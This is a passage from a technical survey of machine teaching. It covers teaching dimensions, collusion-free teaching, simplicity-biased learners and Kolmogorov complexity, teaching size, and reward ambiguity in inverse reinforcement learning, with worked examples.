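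Preferences can make even thresholds at rational numbers teachable with finitely many examples. If the learner prefers fractions with smaller denominators, a teacher can convey the threshold 3/4 by showing that 2/3 gets a yes and 3/4 a no. The thresholds that fit are those above 2/3 and up to 3/4, and all of them except 3/4 have denominators larger than 4, so the learner picks 3/4. The same method teaches every rational threshold with two examples, although none of them has a finite teaching set in the original sense. This preference resembles one for short descriptions, but its only purpose here is to reduce the number of examples needed.

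### Collusion

If teacher and learner may agree on anything beforehand, teaching becomes trivial. They can number the functions and the inputs, and the teacher can show the seventh input to mean the seventh function, whatever that input's label is. One example is then always enough if there are at least as many inputs as functions, but it is only a code for the function's number and gives no evidence about the function itself.

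The usual safeguard is a condition that Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996. The teacher's examples must be correctly labeled, and a learner that identifies a function from them must still identify it after any number of further correct examples. This rules out the numbering code, because a further example might be the signal for another function. The condition also makes practical sense, because a demonstrator seldom controls everything a learner sees.

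Ordinary teaching sets, recursive teaching and preference-based teaching all meet the condition, but some plausible schemes don't. Zilles and colleagues give an example with thresholds on three ordered points. In the clerk's terms, suppose the teacher signals "refund from day 2" by showing that day 1 gets no refund, and "refund from day 3" by showing that day 3 gets one. Either signal works alone, but both examples are correct under both rules, so a learner that sees both cannot tell which rule the teacher meant.

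Kirkpatrick and colleagues asked how few examples any scheme can use while meeting the condition. In their answer, *no-clash teaching*, the teacher assigns each function a set of correct examples so that no two functions clash. Two functions *clash* if each is consistent with the other's examples. They prove that some learner meets the condition exactly when the assignment has no clashes, so no scheme that meets it can need fewer examples. For the single-points class, the teacher can assign each working lock the setting that opens it and the broken lock any one failure. A working lock never clashes with the broken one, because the working lock's example is a setting that opens it, and no setting opens the broken lock. The no-clash teaching dimension of this class is 1.

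No-clash teaching can also need fewer examples than the other models. For instance, there are four yes/no functions on two inputs, a and b. A teacher can assign "a no" to the function that always says no, "a yes" to the one that always says yes, "b no" to the one that says yes only to a, and "b yes" to the one that says yes only to b. No two of these assignments clash, so one example identifies each function. Functions of four bits have 16 inputs, which can be split into eight pairs. Using one example per pair, the teacher can identify any of the 65,536 functions with eight examples, whereas the preference-based model needs 16.

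The saving seems to come from a code shared by teacher and learner. A learner shown only that the answer to b is no concludes that the answer to a is yes, although b has no bearing on a. The Goldman–Mathias condition permits this because further correct examples cannot overturn the conclusion. Zilles and colleagues proposed a different test, which requires a scheme to work the same way when the inputs are renamed or an input's labels are swapped. There is still no agreed definition of collusion.

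### An open question and a proof that fails

Moran and colleagues treat the comparison with VC dimension as a way to ask whether exact teaching is much harder than approximate learning. It can be with ordinary teaching sets, as the locks show. For recursive teaching, Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite a proof by Hu and others that a finite class of VC dimension d has recursive teaching dimension at most about 39.4 d². Simon and Zilles conjectured a bound proportional to d. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) gives some support for this, with a bound of 2d + 2 for certain ways of dividing a network in two.

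The recursive teaching dimension can exceed the VC dimension. Manfred Warmuth found the smallest class in which it does. Its ten functions on five inputs can be written as the strings 10001 and 10101 and their rotations. Its VC dimension is 2 and its recursive teaching dimension is 3, but its no-clash dimension is 2. Kirkpatrick and colleagues knew of no class whose no-clash dimension exceeds its VC dimension, and asked whether one exists.

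*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026) offers a proof that no finite class has a no-clash teaching dimension larger than its VC dimension, d. The method is to find sets of d labeled examples that each fit exactly one function, and to use each set as the teaching set for that function. Those functions are then removed, and the search is repeated among the rest. If this process always continues until no functions remain, no two functions clash, because the examples for a function removed earlier fit none of the functions removed later.

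The proof depends on a false lemma, that every round finds at least one such set. In Warmuth's class, the four possible patterns on the first two inputs occur two, three, three and two times among the ten functions. The counts are the same for the first and third inputs, and every other pair of inputs is a rotation of one of these two. Every pair of labeled examples therefore fits at least two functions, so the process stops before removing anything. The proof would also have shown that the recursive teaching dimension never exceeds the VC dimension, but it does in Warmuth's class.

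The inequality itself may still be true. In October 2026, Khazaliya and Kuske described it as open in *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* and proved it for one family of classes. Each function in these classes picks out a point in a network and its direct neighbors, where the network can be drawn flat without any links crossing. Two examples per function are always enough for these classes, but deciding whether one is enough is NP-complete.

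Sometimes a person can't choose inputs freely and has to select examples from an existing record. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, prove that on the order of d² log² d examples from any record, together with a few extra bits, are enough to reconstruct all its labels, however long the record is. A system of AI agents running on Gemini 4 found the proof autonomously. The reconstructed function agrees with the record but may differ from the intended function elsewhere, so the selected examples are not necessarily a teaching set.

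### Learners that misjudge the examples

All these models assume that the learner can check without error whether a function fits an example, but people and language models can't always do so. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026), in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, point out that one checking error can make a learner discard the intended function for good, just as a wrong label can. They therefore require only that an example set lead the learner, with probability at least p, to a function that agrees with the intended one on at least a share q of the inputs.

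The best examples exclude many rivals and are also easy to check. Suppose the rule is "ends in 7" and the rival is "is prime". The number 27, labeled yes, excludes the rival only if the learner notices that 27 isn't prime. The number 13, labeled no, excludes it more reliably, because few learners will doubt that 13 is prime.

Telle and colleagues tested this with GPT-5-nano, a small language model, set to minimal reasoning. The five possible rules were "multiple of 5", "of 7", "of 11", "of 13" and "of 17". For every number up to 1,000, they asked the model 20 times per rule whether the number fit, and recorded how often it was wrong. They then took numbers that fit exactly one rule and asked the model 100 times per number which rule it was. For numbers that the model had checked reliably, it chose the wrong rule less than 10% of the time, and often never. For other numbers, the error rate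 was often above 50% and sometimes 100%. With pairs of numbers, one that fit the rule and one that didn't, the relationship was weaker but still present. The prompt named the five candidates, so the task was closer to arithmetic than to learning a rule from scratch. Stronger models make almost no mistakes on these checks, so looking for the effect in them would require harder material.

### What teacher and learner have to share

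If the intended function is outside the learner's class, as "sunny or cloudy" was for Mitchell's learner, the examples can single out a wrong function. Suppose a lock opens for two settings, but the learner considers only locks that open for at most one setting. After the learner sees the lock open once, only one function in its class fits, and that function wrongly predicts that the other setting will not open the lock.

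The teacher also has to know which other functions are in the class. For the mouse, a single step can be a teaching set if the cheese rule and the corner rule are the only candidates, but not if the learner also considers mixtures of the two.

Sometimes the learner needs to know a limit that no small set of examples can convey. Goldman and Kearns study rules that output yes if at least one of k conditions holds, where each condition requires certain bits to be on. Teaching such a rule takes at most k plus the total number of bits in the conditions, counted in examples, but only if the learner knows k. Otherwise, the examples can show that a condition is needed but cannot rule out extra ones.

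The models with a helpful teacher also require the teacher and learner to share a convention. If a learner sees 100 random settings of a 20-switch lock fail to open it, and assumes that a helpful teacher chose them, it concludes that the lock is broken, although 1,048,476 untried settings might still open it. The Goldman–Mathias condition does not prevent this error, because it only covers examples added to those of a teacher who follows the convention. The opposite mismatch is just as bad, because a teacher who shows one failure and stops tells a learner without the convention almost nothing.

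Finally, the preference-based dimension assumes the preference order that needs the fewest demonstrations, but a real learner has its own order. If it ranks every working lock above the broken one, teaching the broken lock again takes all 2^n demonstrations.

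## What changes when the learner prefers simple functions

One natural rule for a learner is to prefer simpler functions, as people often say scientists do. The demonstrations then only have to rule out rivals that are at least as simple as the intended function. There are finitely many of these, even if the hypothesis class contains every computable function.

To measure simplicity, we need a language in which strings of 0s and 1s describe functions. The *description length* of a function is the number of bits in its shortest description. If the language is a general-purpose programming language, this number is the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*. A learner with a *simplicity preference* returns the function with the shortest description among those consistent with the demonstrations.

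### Why a finite set always exists

Suppose the shortest description of the intended function is k bits long. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 binary strings of at most k bits, so at most 2^(k+1) − 2 other descriptions are as short or shorter. Some of these describe nothing, and some describe the intended function again. Each of the rest describes a function that differs from the intended one on at least one input. For each of these functions, the demonstrator shows the correct answer on one such input. The intended function is then the simplest one consistent with the demonstrations, so the learner returns it.

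Functions with longer descriptions may still fit the examples, but the learner never returns them. Further correct examples don't change the outcome, as with any preference-based teaching. *The teaching size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019) proves the result for computer programs by using one conflicting example for each program that comes before the intended one.

No finite record of sums excludes every function like quus. But a program for quus would normally be longer than one for addition, because it would contain the addition program plus a test for numbers of 57 or more. The learner therefore prefers addition even without seeing a sum on which the two differ. If another deviant function has a program as short as the one for addition, a single well-chosen sum excludes it.

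The proof assumes that the demonstrator can show every distinguishing input with its correct answer. It also sets a very high limit on the number of examples, 2,046 for a function with a 10-bit description and about 2.5 × 10^30 for one with a 100-bit description. The number needed is usually far smaller, because one example can exclude many rivals. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (Hernández-Orallo and Telle, 2018) uses a theorem by Kushilevitz and others that the smallest teaching sets in a class of N functions contain at most 2√N examples on average. At most 2,047 functions have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer, so their average is at most about 90.

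Hernández-Orallo and Telle also ask how many examples a teacher needs on average when simple functions come up more often than complicated ones. In their main case, the simplest function has probability 1/2, the next two have 1/8 each, the next four have 1/32 each, and so on. They give an upper bound of 1 + √2, or about 2.4 examples. But their calculation counts only half the functions of each length, and it treats an average over all functions up to a given length as the average for functions of exactly that length. Correcting both steps gives a bound just under 10. The average number of examples stays small because half the time the teacher has to teach the simplest function, which the learner returns without any examples.

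### An example with sixteen numbers

Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 16 and the intended rule is "multiples of 4 except 12", so the correct answer is yes for 4, 8 and 16 and no for the rest. A demonstrator who worries that the learner might choose "even", "multiple of 4" or "equals 8" could show that 4 and 8 get a yes and 6 and 12 get a no. The 6 excludes "even", the 12 excludes "multiple of 4", and the 4 excludes "equals 8".

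But "power of 2" fits all four examples. It is simpler than the intended rule, so the learner returns it and wrongly answers yes to 1 and 2. More examples don't necessarily help. The learner could see the correct answers for all fourteen numbers from 3 to 16 and still choose "power of 2", although adding just "2 no" would rule it out.

Whether these five examples are enough depends on what else the learner can describe. Suppose its language has 19 basic rules, namely "even", "multiple of 4", "power of 2" and "equals n" for each of the 16 numbers. It can also add one exception to any basic rule, which always lengthens the description by the same amount. This gives 19 + 304 = 323 descriptions, none longer than the intended rule's. One of them, "power of 2 except 2", still fits the five examples. It differs from the intended rule only at 1, so the demonstrator must also show "1 no".

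With that example added, the 6 is no longer needed, because 2 and 12 together exclude every version of "even" with at most one exception. Five examples are therefore enough against the other 322 descriptions: 4 and 8 with a yes, and 1, 2 and 12 with a no. These examples still fit 2^11 = 2,048 of the possible functions on the sixteen numbers, and the learner chooses among those by simplicity.

In a richer language, the learner might also consider "power of 2 greater than 2". On the numbers from 1 to 16, this is the same function as "multiples of 4 except 12", so no example can or needs to separate the two descriptions. If the inputs ran up to 20, the descriptions would give different outputs for 20, and an example with that input would separate them.

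### Catching every small circuit

In *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, Lipton and Young prove a much better bound for rivals that are far simpler than the intended function. They measure simplicity using *circuits*, which are networks of gates (such as "and", "or" and "not") that compute yes-or-no functions of n bits. Describing a circuit with s gates takes about s log s bits, because the description must specify which gates feed each gate.

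If no circuit with about n·s gates computes the intended function, then there is a set of about s log s inputs such that every circuit with at most s gates gives a wrong answer on at least one of them. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a circuit with at most s gates and the other picks an input, and both may choose at random. The second player wins if the circuit gives the wrong answer on that input.

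1. *Minimax.* By von Neumann's theorem on such games, there is a number v with two properties. Some random mix of circuits errs with probability at most v on every input, and some random mix of inputs makes every circuit err with probability at least v.
2. *Majority vote.* Suppose v were 1/3 or less. Draw about 12.5n circuits from the mix and let them vote. On any given input, the chance that at least half of them are wrong is below 1 in 2^n. There are only 2^n inputs, so some draw gives a vote that is right on all of them. That vote is itself a circuit of about 12.5·n·s gates for the intended function. By assumption no such circuit exists, so v is above 1/3.
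3. *Sampling.* Now draw m inputs from the mix of inputs. Any given circuit is right on all of them with probability below (2/3)^m. If m is more than about 1.7 times the number of bits needed to write down a circuit, the expected number of circuits that make no error is below 1. Some draw of m inputs must therefore catch them all.

For large enough n, Lipton and Young get a stronger result with a few more inputs. Nine inputs per bit of circuit description are enough to make every small circuit err on at least a sixth of those inputs. For example, if circuit descriptions are up to 1,000 bits long, 9,000 inputs are enough for all of the roughly 2^1000 circuits.

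Even with these inputs, a learner may not return the intended function. A circuit can store the examples in a table, using about n gates per example. If the intended function needs more gates than the table, a learner that prefers small circuits will return the table or an even smaller circuit. The theorem excludes only rival functions that are simpler than the intended one by a factor of about n, so the demonstrator still has to rule out those that are simpler by a smaller factor. The theorem also doesn't cover simple intended functions, such as the broken lock that never opens.

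### Random examples and rare disagreements

A learner with a simplicity preference also does well on random examples, as long as it has to be right only on inputs from the same source. Let m be the number of examples and k the description length of the intended function. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give the standard bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate on fresh inputs is at most

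(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

A function that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). If no description in the language is the beginning of another, at most 2^k functions have descriptions of k bits or fewer. The probability that at least one of these functions is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs yet fits all m examples is therefore at most 2^k · e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

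If a function can be described in 100 bits, 10,000 random examples bring the learner's error rate below 0.75% with 99% confidence, even though there are about 10^30 possible rivals. But a rival that differs from the intended function on few enough inputs can still satisfy the bound.

In the mouse's maze, "go to the corner" plausibly has a shorter description than "go to the cheese", because it doesn't require locating the cheese. Suppose the two rules produce different behavior in one maze in a thousand. A random sample of 500 mazes has about a 61% chance of containing no such maze, in which case the learner returns the corner rule. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 random mazes, but a demonstrator who knows what to look for can rule out the corner rule with one chosen maze.

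Yang and colleagues show the same problem in language models that solve nested calculations. For example, to compute add(square(double(2)), 1), a model has to double 2, square the result, and then add 1. An ordinary chain-of-thought model writes all the steps into one growing text and can read all of it at every step. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a separate text, which contains only that subproblem, and passes back the answer. The ordinary model can represent the recursive model's rule with little extra complexity, so its bound for familiar inputs is almost as good.

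The chain-of-thought model can also represent shortcuts. In some of the training data, an intermediate result still visible in the text happened to equal the final answer, so the model could learn to copy it. A learner that prefers short descriptions will choose such a shortcut if it is shorter than the correct rule. In the experiments, the chain-of-thought model matched the recursive model on familiar inputs once it had enough data. On calculations only modestly longer than those in training, its accuracy fell sharply while the recursive model's stayed high. Hiding the irrelevant text removed the shortcut from the hypothesis class, so the data no longer had to rule it out.

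### One sequence for every bounded learner

A demonstrator may not know which learner will see the examples. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal proposed a radio message that would teach human knowledge to extraterrestrials through long sequences of examples. His proposal inspired Juba and Williams to ask, in *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners*, whether one sequence of examples can teach a function to every learner with limited memory. They call this *data design*, in contrast to the usual problem of designing one algorithm for many kinds of data.

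The learner predicts the answer to each example, sees the correct answer, and updates its memory. It has at most s bits of memory and never contradicts an example it has already seen. It need not prefer simple functions, but it can represent only about 2^s different hypotheses.

If the learner only has to be approximately right, random examples are enough for any such learner. By the same counting argument as before, about (s + log(1/δ))/ε examples bring the error rate down to ε with probability 1 − δ. With s = 1,000 bits of memory, an error rate of 1% and a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, this is about 70,000 examples.

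Exact identification is harder. Teaching all the learners that the lock with n switches is broken still takes all 2^n settings, even if the learners are very simple. Juba and Williams show this with one learner for each setting z, which predicts that the lock opens at z until it is shown that z fails. Yet each learner is easy to correct by showing it that z fails, and none makes more than two mistakes.

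Juba and Williams therefore count mistakes instead of examples. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner with s bits of memory makes only about s·(n + log(1/δ)) mistakes on uniformly random examples before it learns the function exactly.

The proof tracks what the learner's memory must contain. An input is *known* in a memory state if at least one sequence of examples leading to that state includes it. Since the learner never contradicts an example it has seen, it must answer every known input correctly, whichever sequence actually produced that state, so it makes mistakes only on unknown inputs.

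Suppose the learner makes s more mistakes and ends in a state where it knows less than a quarter of the inputs that were unknown before. All s mistakes must have fallen among these newly known inputs, which has a probability of at most 4^(−s) for each such state. There are only about 2^s possible states, so the chance of ending in any state of this kind is at most about 2^(−s). Almost every batch of s mistakes therefore reduces the unknown share by at least a quarter. With 20-bit inputs, 49 such batches leave nothing unknown.

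The number of examples can still be huge, because the mistakes may be spread over a sequence that eventually contains every input. Juba and Williams also show that a single fixed sequence works for every learner that a circuit of size s can implement, with each learner making at most about s² log s mistakes. Producing good sequences without randomness would be a major result. For example, if a deterministic exponential-time procedure could produce sequences on which every learner with polynomial-size circuits made fewer than 2^n mistakes on the broken lock, it would prove that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-size circuits.

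A demonstrator who knows the learner needs far fewer examples. For any one learner in this model and any function it can learn, about n·s chosen examples are enough. But the learner must never contradict an earlier example, and Juba and Williams acknowledge that many learning algorithms don't meet this requirement.

### The size of the examples

Even a small set of examples can be impractical to show. Suppose the intended function has a one-line description: "add the two numbers, but answer 5 if either has more than a billion digits". Ordinary addition is simpler and gives the same answer on all smaller numbers, so any set that teaches the intended function must include a number with more than a billion digits.

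Telle and colleagues therefore measure the *teaching size* of a function, the number of bits needed to write down the smallest set of examples that leads the learner to it. They tested this with P3, a language that can express any computation using seven instructions for manipulating strings of 0s and 1s. Their learner tries programs from shortest to longest, taking those of equal length in a fixed alphabetical order, and returns the first one that produces every required output within a time limit. Their teacher tries sets of examples from smallest to largest and records the first set that leads the learner to each program.

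One of the target programs moves the first symbol of a string to the end, so that 10010 becomes 00101. A single example is not enough to teach it. The example 0100 → 1000 also fits a shorter program that drops the first symbol and always writes a 0 at the end. The example 10010 → 00101 fits a similar program that always writes a 1. Together, the examples rule out both shortcuts, and the learner finds the intended program, which has eleven instructions.

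The main experiment covered sets with at most seven symbols in total. After Telle and colleagues removed contradictory and trivial sets, 17,252 remained, and these led to 5,062 different programs. The smallest set that led to each program had one example for 663 programs, two for 2,563, three for 1,689 and four for 147.

Allowing more examples sometimes reduced the total number of symbols the teacher needed. One program changes the first symbol, copies the string and writes a 1 at the end. Teaching it with one example took nine symbols (0000 → 10001). Teaching it with two examples took four symbols in total, with an empty input giving 01 and the input 1 giving 1. When Telle and colleagues allowed only one example per set, the learner also returned more programs that just wrote out a fixed answer.

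With a more efficient code for the examples, the sets almost always took fewer bits than the programs they taught. Telle and colleagues see this as a reason to teach by example even when the teacher could send the program. However, the search stopped at sets of 15 bits, so it missed any short programs that need larger sets. The saving is also limited to about the length of the learner's code if we ignore the time limit, because "run the learner on these examples" is itself a program for the function. Garcia-Piqueras and Hernández-Orallo (2021) have since extended teaching size to functions taught one after another.

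### Finding the examples

The proof that a finite set exists doesn't provide a way to find it. A demonstrator who wants to exclude every short rival program has to know which programs differ from the intended one, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function.

Hernández-Orallo and Telle show that choosing the best examples can be uncomputable even when learning from them is not. They consider a learner that weighs both a program's length and its running time. Given a teaching set, meaning a set of examples that is enough to identify the intended function, this learner finds the function by a search that always ends. But no algorithm can find the smallest teaching set for every program. If one could, we could also test whether any two programs compute the same function, which no algorithm can do. We would find the smallest teaching set for each program,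 give each set to the learner, and check whether it returned the same program both times. *Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (2016) sorts problems about teaching sets by how undecidable they are.

A fixed time limit removes this obstacle. Telle and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then do both the teacher's and the learner's work for every function that some program computes within the limit on all inputs. Restricting the language can help too. Hernández-Orallo and Telle consider machines that read strings of 0s and 1s and have at most k internal states. If two such machines compute different functions, their outputs differ on some string of at most 2k − 2 symbols. With k = 4, the 127 strings of up to six symbols are therefore enough to tell apart all 57,068 functions that such machines can compute.

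For circuits with a fixed number of input bits, a computer can always find the examples by trying every possibility, but this may take far too long. *Localizability of the approximation method* (2022) gives no polynomial-time algorithm for finding inputs of the Lipton–Young kind for a given function. It notes an exception for deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, where such an algorithm exists under certain unproven assumptions about cryptography and circuit size.

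Finding an error in a particular circuit can be easier. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) gives a fast way to do this for XOR, the function that outputs yes when an odd number of its n input bits are on. The smallest circuits for XOR have 3(n − 1) gates. Given any circuit of that size that computes neither XOR nor its opposite, the method finds an input on which the circuit is wrong. A demonstrator could use this method to correct a learner's current guess without first listing all the rivals.

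### Simple in which language?

The length of a function's description depends on the language it is written in, much as the definition of "green" depended on the language for Goodman's speakers of "grue" and "bleen". If quus is a built-in operation and addition is not, a learner that has seen only sums of numbers below 57 will choose quus. The demonstrator can still rule out quus by showing that 68 + 57 is 125, but has to know that this example is needed.

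The *invariance theorem* says that a function's description lengths in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the function, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for the other. Hernández-Orallo and Telle point out that this constant can be large. If it is c bits, switching languages can multiply the bound on the number of rivals by 2^c. Some finite set of examples is enough in either language, but a set that works for a learner using one language may fail for a learner using the other.

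*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) connects the size of a neural network's weights to description length. Developers often train networks with *weight decay*, which pushes the weights toward zero. Musat studies transformers that apply the same block of layers repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed precision. When K is large, the smallest total weight, suitably measured, that such a network needs to compute a function with Kolmogorov complexity K is close to K / log₂ K. The logarithm appears because most of the information lies in which weights are nonzero, and specifying the position of each one takes roughly log₂ K bits.

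When two functions differ greatly in complexity, a network with the smallest possible weights would therefore favor the one with the shorter program. When their complexity is similar, the approximation is too rough to determine which one the network would favor. Musat's result applies only to the network with the smallest weights that compute the function, and training with weight decay may not find that network.

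## Which rewards explain the same behavior

A learner can look for the goal behind the demonstrated actions instead of a rule that reproduces them. Its hypotheses are then reward functions, and inferring one from observed behavior is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). A learner that knows the mouse wants cheese can plan a path through a maze nobody has filmed, where a list of steps from other mazes wouldn't help.

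Suppose a learner knows the environment exactly and knows the agent's whole policy, which is more than any finite set of demonstrations contains. Any remaining ambiguity about the agent's goal arises because different rewards can explain the same behavior, and more demonstrations in the same environment cannot remove it.

### The inequalities behind an optimal policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. In the version that Amin and Singh use, the agent receives the reward R(s) each time it arrives in state s, including when it arrives there by staying put. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

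(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The symbols have the following meanings:

- R is a column of numbers, the reward of each state.
- P_a is a table of probabilities. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that action a takes the agent from s to s′.
- P_π is the same kind of table for an agent that follows the policy. Row s comes from the table of whichever action π picks in s.
- I is the identity matrix, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹ equals I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …, which adds up the discounted future.

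The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R therefore gives the value of each state, which is the discounted total reward the agent collects from that state onward if it follows the policy. Multiplying by P_a gives the average value of the states that action a leads to. The condition requires that, in every state, this average be at least as high for the policy's action as for any other action. Checking one action at a time is enough, because a policy is optimal if no single change of action can improve it.

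Take three rooms in a row, with γ = 0.9. The agent can stay where it is or go to a neighboring room. It always goes right until it reaches room 3, and then stays there. If the rewards are r₁, r₂ and r₃, room 3 is worth 10r₃, room 2 is worth r₂ + 9r₃, and room 1 is worth r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 8.1r₃. The inequalities then reduce to two:

r₂ ≤ r₃ and r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃

The agent's behavior sets an upper limit on the rewards of rooms 1 and 2 relative to room 3, but no lower limit. If r₃ is 1 and r₂ is 0, any r₁ up to 0.9 fits. An observer who sees only runs that start in room 2 learns less, because the agent never visits room 1. In that case r₁ can be as high as 1, but no higher, or the agent would have gone left.

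The rewards that satisfy the inequalities are the *feasible rewards*. They form a cone, because multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number gives another feasible reward. If every reward must also lie between fixed limits, the feasible rewards form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The all-zero reward is always feasible, because it makes every action equally good.

Ng and Russell proposed a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. As Amin and Singh describe it, the learner picks the reward that maximizes the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best ones, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. The penalty favors rewards that are zero in most states. In the three rooms, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a small penalty, this rule picks (0, 0, 1).

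The preference can select a reward far from the true one. Amin and Singh tested it on simulated 10 by 10 mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The learner saw the agent's whole policy in a single maze. Across 100 random mazes and ten penalty sizes, even the combination with the lowest average error missed the true reward by more than 5 on its worst square.

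### Differences of unit and differences of goal

Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. The first, *representational ambiguity*, is harmless. It arises because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the goal they describe. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same goal. Rescaling every non-constant reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1 removes this ambiguity. Amin and Singh prove that any two reward functions that still differ after this rescaling lead to different behavior in some environment.

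Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best behavior here because the agent keeps collecting rewards forever. Suppose instead that a run ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, and we add 1 to the reward for every step. With γ at 0.9, eating cheese one step away now yields 2, while wandering forever yields 10, so the mouse will avoid the cheese.

Amin and Singh also count the constant reward as representational ambiguity. No observation can rule it out, because an agent that is indifferent to everything may behave exactly like one with a goal. A method that always recognized indifferent agents would therefore misjudge some agents that do have goals. Amin and Singh's definition of success requires the learner to be right only about agents that aren't indifferent.

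*Experimental ambiguity* occurs when two rewards explain the behavior in this environment but would lead to different behavior in another. Under both (0, 0, 1) and (0.85, 0, 1), the agent goes from room 1 to room 3. If the door between rooms 2 and 3 sticks, so that an attempt to go through succeeds only half the time, the worth of room 2 falls from 9 to about 8.2. The agent still leaves room 1 under (0, 0, 1), but it stays under (0.85, 0, 1) because staying forever is worth 8.5.

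Once the learner has excluded the constant reward, only experimental ambiguity can lead it to wrong actions. A learner whose reward differs from the true one only in its units acts correctly everywhere. A learner that assumes (0, 0, 1) when the true reward is (0.85, 0, 1) acts correctly in the original rooms but leaves room 1 by mistake once the door sticks. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) starts from this problem.

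### Potential shaping

In 1999, Ng and others described a larger family of reward changes that do not affect behavior, called *potential shaping*. Each state s can have any number Φ(s) as its *potential*, and the reward for each step from s to s′ increases by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose γ = 0.9, one square of the maze has potential 1, and all others have potential 0. The mouse gets an extra 0.9 for stepping onto that square and loses 1 for stepping off it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and the two cancel. In general, every potential along a run is added once and subtracted once, except the potential of the starting state. All runs from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

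A shaped reward can look like a different goal. Someone who reads a list of the mouse's rewards might conclude that it likes the square with potential 1, although shaping hasn't changed its behavior. Shaping doesn't arise in Amin and Singh's analysis because their rewards depend only on the state where the agent arrives, while a shaping term also depends on the state it left.

### An agent that sometimes takes the worse action

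An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent whose choices also reveal the margin. This *entropy-regularized* agent maximizes its discounted rewards plus a bonus at each step for spreading its choices. The bonus is λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, which is zero if the agent is certain to take one action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Its optimal policy is

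π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

Here Q(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the sum runs over all actions b. The agent takes every action with nonzero probability and takes better actions more often. If λ is 1 and there are only two actions, with Q values that differ by 1, it takes the better one about 73% of the time. As λ approaches 0, the agent comes close to always taking the best action.

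An observer who knows λ and the exact action probabilities can calculate the difference in Q between any two actions as λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)). These differences reveal the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward would make the agent's choices more decisive. A finite record only gives estimates of the probabilities. If an agent picks one of two actions half the time, estimating that probability to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 visits to the state.

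Even exact differences in Q don't determine the rewards, because Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes later. Cao and colleagues prove that one can choose any number v(s) for each state and still explain the policy. For each choice there is exactly one reward function f under which π is optimal and v(s) is the value of each state:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s)

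E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states the action may lead to. A state's value, v, is the most reward the agent can expect from there on, including entropy bonuses.

The formula comes from rearranging the equation for the optimal policy, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − v(s). The rest of the proof shows that v gives the values under this reward. Suppose the true value of some state were higher than v, and take the state where the excess is largest. The equation for values implies that this excess is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, the excess cannot be positive. The same argument rules out a shortfall, so v is correct in every state.

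Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers per state, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves one unknown per state, or n in total. For a mouse in an open 13 by 13 grid with the cheese in a fixed place, there are 169 states and 4 actions, so there are 676 rewards and 507 observable numbers, which leaves 169 free. One of these free numbers only sets a constant, because adding c to every v adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. The others shift reward between actions.

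### Two rooms

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B. The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other room. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent chooses each action half the time in both rooms. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693. Two choices of v give these rewards:

| Room and action | v = 0 in both rooms | v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.693 | −0.593 |
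| A, move | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| B, stay | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| B, move | −0.693 | −1.593 |

For example, the reward for staying in A under the second choice is −0.693 − 0.9 × 1 + 1 = −0.593.

The rewards in the middle column are all equal, so the agent has no reason to favor either action. In the right-hand column, the reward for moving out of A is 0.9 higher than the reward for staying. But an agent that stays will be in A at the next step, where the value is 1 instead of 0, which adds 0.9 after discounting. Both actions in A therefore have a Q of 0.307. In B, staying has a Q of −0.693, and moving has −1.593 + 0.9 = −0.693. The actions are tied in both rooms, so the policy is again 50–50. The values also match the assumed ones, because choosing evenly between two actions adds an entropy bonus of 0.693 to their common Q, giving 1 in A and 0 in B.

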